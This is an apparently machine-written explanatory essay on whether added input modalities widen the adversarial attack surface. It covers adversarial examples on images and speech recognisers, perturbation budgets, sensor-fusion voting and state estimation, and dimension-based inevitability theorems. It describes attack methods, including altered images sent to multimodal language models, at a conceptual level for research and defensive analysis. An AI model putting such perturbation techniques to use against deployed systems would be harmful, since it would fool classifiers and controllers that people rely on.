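# Does adding input modalities unavoidably widen the adversarial attack surface?

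## What does it mean for a new input to widen the attack surface?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to stop them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Early work mostly dealt with models that take one kind of input, but many current systems take several. A chatbot may accept typed text, photographs and speech, and a self-driving car may combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A modality is a kind of input with its own format and its own route into the system, and a system with more than one modality is multimodal.

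Security researchers often say that an added modality widens the attack surface, meaning the places and ways in which an attacker can influence a system. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### Two adversarial examples

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a picture of a panda to fool an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then moved every value in that direction by the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier's answer became "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports. Each pixel's change has little effect by itself in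 such an attack, but the effects add up because they all push the classifier the same way.

Audio can also be used for attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a program that turns recorded speech into text. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong transcriptions at random, and in every case they found an alteration that made DeepSpeech produce exactly the chosen text. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences. Carlini and Wagner knew every parameter of the model and fed it the altered file directly instead of playing it through a loudspeaker, two advantages that a real attacker might lack.

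### Budgets, threat models and fusion

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which would reveal nothing about the classifier. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the size of the change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, such as a pixel value or an audio sample. The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. Image research has conventional budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on a public leaderboard that allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit pixel value runs from 0 to 255.

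Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change the budget allows. For one ImageNet classifier from that leaderboard, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 75.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 53.6% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Another well-known attack left the same classifier at 56.1%. Experiments can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find failures that the last one missed. On CIFAR-10, with its larger budget, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a leading model at 88.74% on clean pictures and 66.10% under attack. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended failure.

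The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. For a multimodal system, the threat model must also specify which inputs the attacker can change.

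A single-source attack changes one modality and leaves the rest clean. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the change δ to input i, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's error. The paper focuses on this case because sensors that are not physically coupled seldom fail together. A joint attack changes several modalities at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives each modality its own change δᵢ and its own limit, ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ. A joint attacker can leave any δᵢ at zero, so under the same limits the strongest joint attack does at least as much damage as any single-source attack.

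How far a false input can spread depends partly on fusion, the step where the model combines its modalities. Early fusion joins the raw inputs, such as by adding a depth map to a colour image as a fourth channel, after red, green and blue. Intermediate fusion uses a separate encoder to turn each input into a list of numbers, called features, which a shared network then processes together. Late fusion gives each modality its own model and averages their answers or takes a vote.

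### What computer security counts

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a program by counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs or vulnerability reports. They tried this on seven versions of Windows by listing twenty features that past attacks had used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, weighting each by how likely an attacker was to use it, and adding up the results. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total.

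Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replace the expert list with a definition. A system's attack surface consists of its entry and exit points (the routines through which data passes in or out), its channels (the means outsiders use to connect to it) and its untrusted data items, such as files that an outsider can write and the system later reads. One system has a larger surface than another if it has everything the other has and at least one more item. They prove that, all else equal, the potential attacks on the larger system include all those on the smaller one and some others. This follows because every exchange possible with the smaller system is also possible with the larger one, and the additional item permits at least one more.

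The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a "potential attack" here is any run of the system in which data goes in or out, whether or not it does harm. Manadhata and Wing say that a large measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities, and they leave the attacker's skill and resources out of the model. They argue for keeping the surface small as a precaution, because software nearly always ships with undiscovered flaws and fewer openings make those flaws harder to reach. They also weight each opening by the damage it permits and the effort it takes to use. By that standard, a microphone on an assistant that can send money should count for more than one on a program that labels birdsong, even if the two audio models are identical.

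Robust accuracy answers a different question. It takes the openings as given, fixes a budget, and asks how often the attacker wins.

### Three claims under one phrase

When someone says that a new modality widens the attack surface, the claim may be any of these:

- There are more ways in. The system now has entry points that it lacked before.
- The systems people build become easier to fool. The multimodal model, as trained, has lower robust accuracy than its single-input counterpart.
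- Every possible system must become easier to fool. Even the best possible multimodal model has lower robust accuracy than the best possible single-input model.

Adding an input gives an attacker more ways in almost by definition, provided the designer takes nothing away. (If a microphone replaces a keyboard, neither attack surface contains the other.) Whether trained models become easier to fool is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the training method. The claim that every possible system becomes easier to fool is mathematical. A single counterexample would refute it, but repeated failures in the laboratory cannot prove it, because somebody may later train a better model.

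A system's attack surface can grow without the system becoming easier to fool. For example, we could attach a microphone to the ImageNet classifier with 53.6% robust accuracy and have the new system discard the sound, so that g(image, sound) = f(image). By Manadhata and Wing's definition, the surface has grown because a new routine takes in data over a new channel. Yet robust accuracy is still 53.6% under the same image budget, however much the attacker can change the sound. The same construction works for any single-input model f, including the best possible one. The best model with two inputs is therefore at least as robust as the best model with one, as long as the task stays the same and the attacker gains no extra power over the image.

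A microphone that the system ignores is an unrealistic example, but it shows that extra exposure does not necessarily cause extra failures. It does not show whether a model can use the sound and stay as hard to fool. Even an ignored microphone can add risk, because the code that receives the sound could contain an ordinary programming error. Counting entry points is meant to flag this kind of risk, which robust accuracy does not measure.

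Trained models can also fall well short of the best possible ones. Yang and colleagues found that a model with three inputs, under attack on one of them, does not necessarily do better than a single-input model under the same attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that redundant information across modalities does not necessarily make a model more robust. Neither result shows that added inputs make trained models easier to fool, because that would require evidence that models with more inputs do worse under attack.

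### What the surveys support

Recent surveys use stronger language. Jain and colleagues describe "new and amplified vulnerabilities" and an "expanded attack surface" in language models that also take images, audio or video. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that such models inherit the weaknesses of every modality and that the threat "amplifies". Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) say in *SoK* that aligning different modalities in one shared space "significantly" increases the attack surface.

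These surveys mainly catalogue attack routes, although "amplifies" suggests a measured rise in how often attacks succeed. Kapoor and colleagues chart which modality an attacker can alter to disturb which other. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 works, 58 of them involving images or video, but their selection rules exclude work on models that take a single input, so the table has no baseline for the multimodal results. They also offer a mechanism in which the image encoder inside a multimodal model often comes from an earlier image-only model and keeps that model's weaknesses. Those weaknesses are new to a language model that has just gained image input, but the original image model already had them.

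Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, did run an experiment. They altered the images that two open models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, received along with a question, and both models' answers got worse. This confirms that attackers can use the image input. But the experiment compares the two vision models only with each other and includes no text-only model. All four works support the claim that a new input adds ways to attack a model, but none tests either of the other two claims.

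### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Fox and colleagues would have had trouble finding a text-only counterpart, since a model that cannot process images has no meaningful score on questions about pictures. New modalities often come with new tasks, and then "more robust than before" has no clear meaning. Even on a shared task, the choice of measure matters. If one model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% under attack and another's drops from 70% to 55%, the first loses more accuracy but still answers correctly more often.

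The budgets are a worse problem, because pixels and sound pressure share no unit. Carlini and Wagner's 31 decibels means that the peak of the added noise was about 3% of the recording's peak. An image budget of 8/255 is also about 3%, but this is a coincidence, because that budget is a fraction of the full brightness scale, however bright or dim the photograph is. Combining both changes in one ℓ2 norm doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the audio is stored. The same noise measures more than 30,000 times larger when samples are whole numbers up to 32,767 than when they are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

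Experimenters mostly avoid the issue by giving each modality its own perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues tested models that judge a speaker's sentiment, allowing changes of up to 8/256 on video frames, 0.8 on audio features and one replaced word per sentence of text. If the text attack does the most damage, the model might rely too heavily on text, or replacing a word might be a bigger change than the others. We can't tell which, because there is no common scale for comparing changes across modalities.

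Human perception is one candidate for a common scale. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid their changes beneath sounds that mask them, then checked with listeners that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Researchers could run a similar test on pictures, but hardly on lidar, which nobody perceives directly. Another candidate is the money or effort an attack requires, which would apply to every sensor but changes whenever someone publishes a better tool.

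Giving each input its own perturbation budget also increases the total change an attacker can make. With an ℓ2 budget of ε on each of two inputs, the combined change can reach √2 × ε, whereas a shared budget would force the attacker to divide ε between them. Under ℓ∞, separate and shared budgets are equivalent because both cap the change to each coordinate at ε, so every new coordinate can also change by up to ε. An experimenter who adds a modality and keeps the same ε for each input therefore allows the attacker a larger overall perturbation.

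The attack surface also depends on which inputs an attacker can reach. A system that takes a majority vote of three sensors, each sufficient for the answer, withstands an attacker who can disturb only one of them but fails against one who can disturb two. A new input can also give more people a way to attack. Strangers can't influence an assistant that reads only what its owner types, but once it also looks at pictures from the web, any stranger who can post a picture can try. Attacks may well succeed more often as a result, even if the model handles its old inputs exactly as before.

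## Can a system use an extra input without being exposed through it?

Once a model is finished, giving an attacker access to a second input cannot raise its robust accuracy, because the attacker can always leave that input unchanged. This doesn't settle whether to add an input, because it compares two attackers on the same model, while a designer deciding whether to add a microphone is comparing two models. Let R₁ be the highest robust accuracy that any image-only model can reach, and R₂ the highest that any model with both image and sound inputs can reach. R₂ is at least R₁, because a two-input model can ignore the sound.

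Both statements can be true at once. Suppose the best image-only model has a robust accuracy of 60%. A model that also takes audio might score 70% when the attacker can alter only the image and 45% when the attacker can alter both inputs. In the second case, the designer would do better to ignore the audio and use the image-only model, so the best two-input design can't score below 60%.

Training may not find the best two-input model, though. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained models on text and images and then took the images away. In 26 of 27 settings these models did worse than models trained on text alone, so they had not learned to do without the image. (This was a test of missing inputs, with no attacker.)

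### Using an input within a budget

People add a microphone to a system so that it can use the sound. If it does, then for at least one image, two different sounds lead to different answers. At most one of those answers is right, so an attacker who can substitute any sound can make the system fail on that image.

If the attacker has complete control of the sound, the reply is correct, and using the sound gains nothing. Replacing the real sound with silence turns any two-input model into an image-only model. This model does at least as well under attack as the original, because silence was one of the sounds the attacker could have chosen. R₂ therefore equals R₁.

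Most threat models instead give the attacker a perturbation budget, so what matters is whether a change within that budget can alter the answer. Suppose a system listens for an alarm tone. On clean recordings, the tone's measured level is close to 0 when the alarm is off and close to 10 when it is on, and the system uses 5 as its threshold. If the attacker can shift the level by at most 1, they can't change any answer, even though the system depends entirely on the microphone. If the camera alone allowed only 60% robust accuracy on the same task, adding the microphone raises it to 100%.

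The distance between clean inputs and the point where the answer changes protects this system. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) defines this distance as the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a wrong answer tie with the right one. For late fusion, it proves a lower bound on the distance that grows with the right answer's lead within each modality. Adding an input where the right answer has a large lead can therefore make the whole model harder to fool. Trained classifiers often have very small leads, however, as when a slightly altered image of a panda was classified as a gibbon.

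### Shared and unshared information

Inputs are redundant if each suffices for the answer, and complementary if each carries something the others lack. Many real inputs are a mixture. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, separate the two parts in a simple linear model, where the quantity to predict is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃.

One source supplies z₁ and z₃, and the other supplies z₂ and z₃. With a camera and a lidar, z₁ might be colour, z₂ depth, and z₃ whether an object is present. A predictor that makes no errors on clean data must give z₁ and z₂ the weights β₁ and β₂, because each comes from only one source. But it can take z₃ from either source or from both, with any weights g₁ and g₂ that add up to β₃.

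Suppose an attacker can change one source by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. When each z is a single number, an attack on the camera can move the prediction by up to ε√(β₁² + g₁²), and an attack on the lidar can move it by up to ε√(β₂² + g₂²). Let β₁ and β₂ be 1 and β₃ be 4. A predictor that takes z₃ only from the lidar can be off by about 4.1ε when the lidar is attacked, while one that splits the weight evenly is off by at most about 2.2ε whichever source is attacked. Both are perfect on clean data, so comparing their clean accuracy would not reveal which is safer. No split can reduce the worst-case error from either source below ε, because the predictor also uses information that only that source has.

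Kim and Ghosh did their main calculation for random noise, but the same sums of squared weights also determine the effect of an adversarial attack. One of their results resembles the ignored microphone, except that the predictor ignores only part of an input. If β₂² is at least β₁² + β₃², the safest predictor takes the shared information entirely from the camera and uses the lidar only for what the camera can't supply.

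If the two sources are fully redundant, so that β₁ and β₂ are zero, splitting the weight evenly between them does not reduce accuracy. An attacker who changes one source by ε then moves the prediction half as far as in a single-source system, and one who changes both by ε moves it just as far as in that system. The worst case is therefore no worse, even though the system uses the second input and the attacker has a separate budget for it.

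### Outvoting the attacker

Averaging sensor readings protects against small changes, but an attacker who can set one sensor to any value can shift the average as far as they like. A vote withstands changes of any size, as long as they affect few enough sensors.

Suppose each of 2s + 1 sensors is enough to determine the right answer on its own, and an attacker controls at most s of them. The other s + 1 sensors give the right answer and outvote the rest. With only s + 1 sensors, the attacker may leave just one clean. Its disagreement with the others shows that something is wrong, but the system can't tell which answer is right. When the attacker controls one sensor, two sensors are therefore enough to detect the attack, and three are enough to correct it.

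A vote among three sensors uses all of them, because any one sensor decides the outcome when the other two disagree. On clean inputs the other two never disagree, so an attacker with access to only one sensor cannot change the outcome. Each sensor can therefore change some answers, as any input in use must, but only in situations that a single-source attack cannot create.

Few physical systems have several sensors that each suffice. A car or a chemical plant may measure a speed here and a pressure there, and a computer combines the readings over time, using equations for how the system behaves. The goal is to work out the state, meaning the quantities (such as positions and speeds) that determine what the system does next. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found exactly how many attacked sensors this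 kind of estimate can survive. In their model the state x and the readings y follow

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attack e(t) is zero for clean sensors and can take any value for the others. The attacker may control up to q sensors, and the set of attacked sensors stays the same over time.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a method for recovering the true state exists if and only if any two different states give different clean readings on more than 2q sensors. To see why, suppose states a and b give different clean readings on only 2q sensors. When the truth is a, the attacker can make q of those sensors read as they would under b. The same readings would appear if the truth were b and the attacker had made the other q sensors read as they would under a, so no calculation can tell the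 two cases apart. If every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors, this confusion can't arise, because two attacks on q sensors each can't cover all the differences.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, put the condition in a form that is easier to check. To withstand s attacked sensors, the system must still be able to determine the state after losing any 2s sensors. This matches the voting rule, where removing 2s of 2s + 1 sensors leaves one, which is enough. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, show that attacks on q sensors can be detected if the state can still be determined after removing any q sensors, half as many as correction requires.

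Counting sensors can overstate the protection. Lee and colleagues simulated three rotating masses joined in a row by springs. Three sensors measured the masses' angles, and two measured the differences between neighbouring angles. A majority vote among five sensors could correct two attacks, but this system can correct only one. If all three masses turn by the same amount, the differences stay at zero, so only the three angle sensors register the turn. An attacker who controls those three can report a rotation that never happened, and the other two sensors' readings will be consistent with it. When Lee and colleagues fed false data into just one angle sensor, their estimator still tracked the true motion.

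The method that reaches the theoretical limit looks for the smallest set of tampered sensors that could explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They offer a faster substitute that may correct fewer attacks. They also assume that the system follows exactly known linear equations and that its sensors have no noise. Lee and colleagues allow for limited noise and show that the error in the estimate is then at most a fixed multiple of the noise level. Neither result covers a neural network that interprets camera images, but both prove that a system can depend on all its inputs and remain correct when an attacker makes arbitrary changes to some of them.

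A system that can only detect an attack must still decide how to respond. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of which sensors are under attack and switches off those it suspects. It also chooses control commands that make the estimates from different sets of sensors diverge, which helps to identify the false readings.

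### Sensors that report a range

Two working thermometers rarely give the same number, so a vote on their readings would find no majority. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor instead reports an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The algorithm returns the range between the lowest and highest points that meet this condition.

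Suppose three thermometers report 18–21, 20–23 and 40–42 degrees, and at most one is faulty. The true temperature must then lie in at least two of the intervals, which leaves 20–21, a narrower range than any single reading. A faulty sensor can do more damage by reporting a wide range. If the third thermometer reports 0–100, every point from 18 to 23 lies in at least two intervals, and the combined answer is wider than either good reading. Adding a fourth thermometer that reports 19–22 narrows the answer to 19–22, because the true temperature must now lie in at least three intervals.

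Marzullo proves that if f sensors are faulty and can report intervals of any width, a system needs more than 3f sensors in total to guarantee an answer no wider than some working sensor's interval. If the system can recognise and discard readings that are too wide, 2f + 1 sensors are enough for a comparable guarantee. If it can recognise every failed sensor, one working sensor is enough. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors with between one and seven of them faulty, and Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

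### Wrong actions and blocked actions

A range of possible values does not settle when the system should act. Marzullo considers a chemical reactor in which a catalyst is safe to add only above a certain pressure. The controller should add it only if every pressure in the range is high enough. The reactor also has a relief valve that must open when the pressure gets too high, and the controller should open it if any pressure in the range is dangerous. The valve will then sometimes open when the actual pressure is safe, but that is better than risking an explosion.

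The same choice arises when several sensors each give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a machine has three sensors, and an attacker who targets all of them has an independent 0.2 probability of fooling each one. The attacker's chance of triggering an action that shouldn't happen, or of preventing one that should, depends on how many yes answers the machine requires before it acts.

| The machine acts if | Chance of triggering a wrong action | Chance of blocking a right action |
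|---|---|---|
| its only sensor says yes | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| any one of three says yes | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| at least two of three say yes | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| all three say yes | 0.008 | 0.488 |

If any one sensor can start the action, the attacker fails only when all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. That leaves a 0.488 chance of a wrong action, more than double the 0.2 for a machine with one sensor. Under majority vote, the attacker must fool exactly two sensors (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three (0.2³ = 0.008), for a total probability of 0.104. If all three must agree, the chance of a wrong action falls to 0.008, but the attacker can now block a legitimate action by fooling any one sensor, with probability 0.488.

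So the same three sensors can make a machine much easier or much harder to fool, depending on the rule that combines them and on what the attacker wants. Requiring agreement suits a door lock, where a wrongly refused entry is usually just a nuisance, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency brake. Majority vote is the only one of the three rules that beats a single sensor whichever outcome the attacker wants, and it does so only if the attacks are fairly weak. If the attacker fools each sensor with probability 0.8, the majority is wrong with probability 0.896.

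### Shared weaknesses

All of these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Marzullo's method also relies on the designer choosing sensors that fail independently, which is a reasonable goal when the concern is wear or bad luck. An attacker, however, can look for an attack that works on several sensors at once. If the three sensors are identical cameras running identical software, a pattern that fools one may fool them all. In the extreme case, where an attack fools either every sensor or none, the chance of a wrong action is 0.2 under all three rules, the same as with one sensor.

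Even a little overlap between the sensors' failures makes the best figure in the table, the 0.008 chance of fooling all three, much worse. Suppose that on one occasion in ten either all the sensors fail or none do, and that they are independent the rest of the time. Each sensor still fails with probability 0.2, but the chance of fooling all three rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.027, more than three times as high. Adding more sensors with the same weakness can't bring it below 0.02. The chance of fooling a majority vote rises proportionally less, from 0.104 to about 0.114, because it was already closer to the 0.2 for a single sensor.

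The theorems about voting and state estimation assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls, though they don't assume the sensors are independent. A shared weakness makes that limit easier to exceed. If one trick works on every camera of a certain model, a designer has to count all those cameras as attacked together, and three such cameras among five sensors are already too many.

This is an argument for adding a different kind of input instead of another copy of an existing one. Marzullo points out that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer, because gas pressure depends on temperature, and a trick that misleads a thermometer may well not affect the gauge. Different sensors can still share a weak point. In the model used by Fawzi and colleagues, an attack on a sensor can also represent an attack on the link that carries its readings, so if a thermometer and a pressure gauge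 send their data over the same insecure link, a single intrusion can compromise both.

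## Does high input dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

A model's input dimension is how many numbers it takes in, and adding a modality nearly always raises it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and one second of speech recorded at 16 kHz adds 16,000. From 2018 on, several research groups proved that, under certain conditions, every classifier of high-dimensional data has adversarial examples, whatever its design or training. If real inputs met those conditions, each added modality might seem to bring a system closer to unavoidable failure.

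An extra input need not lower the best achievable robustness, as in the earlier example of the ignored microphone. That result and the dimension theorems are both correct, and the theorems' assumptions explain why they don't conflict.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

On a globe of radius 1, about 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. In more dimensions, a sphere is the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre, and its equator is the set of those points whose first coordinate is zero. With 101 coordinates, about 68% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator. With 3,072 coordinates, all but a few points in a hundred million do.

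This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With n coordinates, a typical one has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 when n is 3,072, so a first coordinate as large as 0.1 is very rare. By symmetry, the same is true of any other equator.

In high dimensions, a half sphere and the points within a short distance of it cover nearly the whole sphere. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that holds at least half the total volume. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), the share of the space farther than ε from such a set shrinks roughly like exp(−nε²), where n is the dimension, so doubling the distance has about the same effect as quadrupling the dimension.

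### From geometry to a theorem about classifiers

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to prove limits on every classifier. In the simplest case, all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the attacker can move an input by up to ε along the sphere's surface. The proof has five steps.

1. Pick a class, say "cat", to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. With two or more classes, at least one always qualifies. The other labels together then cover at least half the sphere.
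2. Enlarge the region with the other labels by adding every point within ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on how much a region must grow when enlarged in this way. (The best-known one states that, of all shapes with a given volume, a ball has the smallest surface.) On the sphere, any region covering at least half grows to at least the size that a half sphere would.
3. An enlarged half sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the whole.
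4. A cat picture is safe only if the classifier labels it "cat" and gives every point within ε the same label. Safe points therefore lie outside the enlarged region, so they make up at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
5. Cat pictures may be more common among the safe points than elsewhere. Let V be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The share of cat pictures that are safe is then at most V times the share of the sphere that is safe.

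A random cat picture is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The argument never uses the classifier's architecture or the shape of its regions. It also carries over to the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, because neither distance is ever longer than the route along the surface. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

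| Peak density V | 101 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.9999999 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.9999997 |
| 1 million | no information | 0.87 |
| 10 million | no information | no information |

When V is 1, cat pictures are spread evenly over the whole sphere. This is an odd case, because the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to cats and so misclassifies at least half of the cat pictures even without an attack. Two classes that each fill half the sphere have V = 2. With 3,072 coordinates, the theorem still implies that nearly every input in at least one of these classes is either misclassified or close to an adversarial example.

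At that dimension, the bound becomes negative, and therefore vacuous, once V exceeds about 7.4 million. In high dimensions, slightly narrowing a class's range in every dimension can raise V that much. Shrinking every side of a 3,072-dimensional cube by just over half a percent, for example, reduces its volume by a factor of 7.4 million. A class confined to the part of the sphere more than 0.1 above the equator has a peak density above the threshold, and a classifier that divides the sphere at the equator protects every member of the class.

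### When the true label changes too

Shafahi and colleagues count any small change that leads to a different label as an adversarial example, even if the altered picture belongs to the other class. Suppose cats fill one half of the sphere and dogs the other, and a classifier labels every point correctly. Nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator, so nearly every cat has an "adversarial example" on the other side that is actually a dog, correctly labeled.

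Almost every picture of a cat would then be a tiny change away from a genuine picture of a dog. The theorem holds for any labeling, including the one people give. So if small changes to a picture don't change how people label it, real classes can't be spread out as evenly as a low V requires.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) by counting only real mistakes. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With n = 500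 coordinates, Φ⁻¹(p)/√n is about 0.10 for a classifier that is 99% accurate. Cutting the errors to one in a million only doubles this figure, to about 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million such points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. When they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

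The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes, but a classifier can do this task without making any. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose mathematical form suited the two spheres, and it learned a perfect boundary with no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it again made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but it did have adversarial examples. On this task, high dimension made extremely rare errors matter a great deal, but the errors were avoidable.

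### Other spaces with concentration

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a version of the argument about mistakes for any space with concentration of measure, not just spheres. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. If the space is concentrated enough, expanding this error region by a small distance makes it cover at least half of all inputs, and expanding it again makes it cover nearly all of them. An attacker can therefore move a typical input to a nearby mistake.

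One of their cases is directly relevant to systems with many inputs. If an input consists of n independent parts, the attacker needs to replace only on the order of √n of them. The voting rule, under which 101 redundant sensors withstand an attacker who controls 50 of them, is consistent with this result because redundant sensors are not independent. They all measure the same thing, so their readings agree. The vote also makes no errors on clean inputs, so there is no error region to enlarge.

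Shafahi and colleagues raise the possibility that nearby errors exist but are too hard to find. For inputs made of independent parts, though, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning the computation needed grows manageably with input size. The difficulty of finding errors therefore offers no general protection for such inputs.

### Images from a smooth generator

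Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture. These latent numbers might stand for the lighting or the position of an object. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the latent numbers by some distance changes the picture by at most L times that distance.

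If no class accounts for more than half the pictures, the share that a change of length η can push to another label is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is about 0.83. When the data are scaled so that pictures and latent vectors have the same average length, a typical picture has length about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is then about 20% of a picture's length when d is 100, and about 2% when d is 10,000.

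The bound depends on the number of latent variables and the smoothness of the generator, not on the number of pixels. A lidar scan and a photograph of the same street depend largely on the same positions and shapes, so including the scan could add thousands of new measurements but few new latent variables.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also proved that, under these assumptions, two accurate classifiers usually share adversarial examples, so one change to a picture alters both answers. Combining several models that take the same picture as input may therefore give little protection.

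For a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 from 100 latent numbers, the theorem implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the pictures by a change of at most 10% of the picture's length as a vector. A network given adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, was fooled by a change of 0.2%, so the theorem allows for a classifier about 50 times as robust. If people can only be fooled by large changes, the theorem also implies that a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can't describe natural images.

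### Images in a cube

Computers usually store each pixel value on a fixed scale, which researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. A picture with n values is then a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For this setting Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem much like the one for the sphere. If U is the class's peak density in the cube, a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with probability at least

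1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Their statement of the theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues traced this to a typo and took the correct value from the proof.

This formula doesn't include the dimension n, so with U = 1 and ε = 1 the bound is 0.993 for a cube of any dimension. Dimension matters only when ε is compared with the length of the image vector. A random point in a 3,072-dimensional cube has a length of about 32, so a change of length 1 is about 3% of it. In a 300,000-dimensional cube, the length is about 316 and the same change is about 0.3%.

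The choice of norm also matters. Under the conventional ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1. A simple example shows that this reflects the norm rather than a weakness in the proof. If every pixel can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, the half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5 expands only to the points where that pixel is below 0.531. The expanded region covers 53% of the cube, however many other pixels there are. If the attacker could instead distribute the same total ℓ2 change freely among the pixels, the expanded region would have to cover more than 99.99% of a 3,072-dimensional cube.

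### Copying pixels changes nothing

U and ε can both change with n, so a larger input need not be more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues made this precise using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a b-by-b block of copies. With b = 4, this raises the input dimension from 784 to 12,544.

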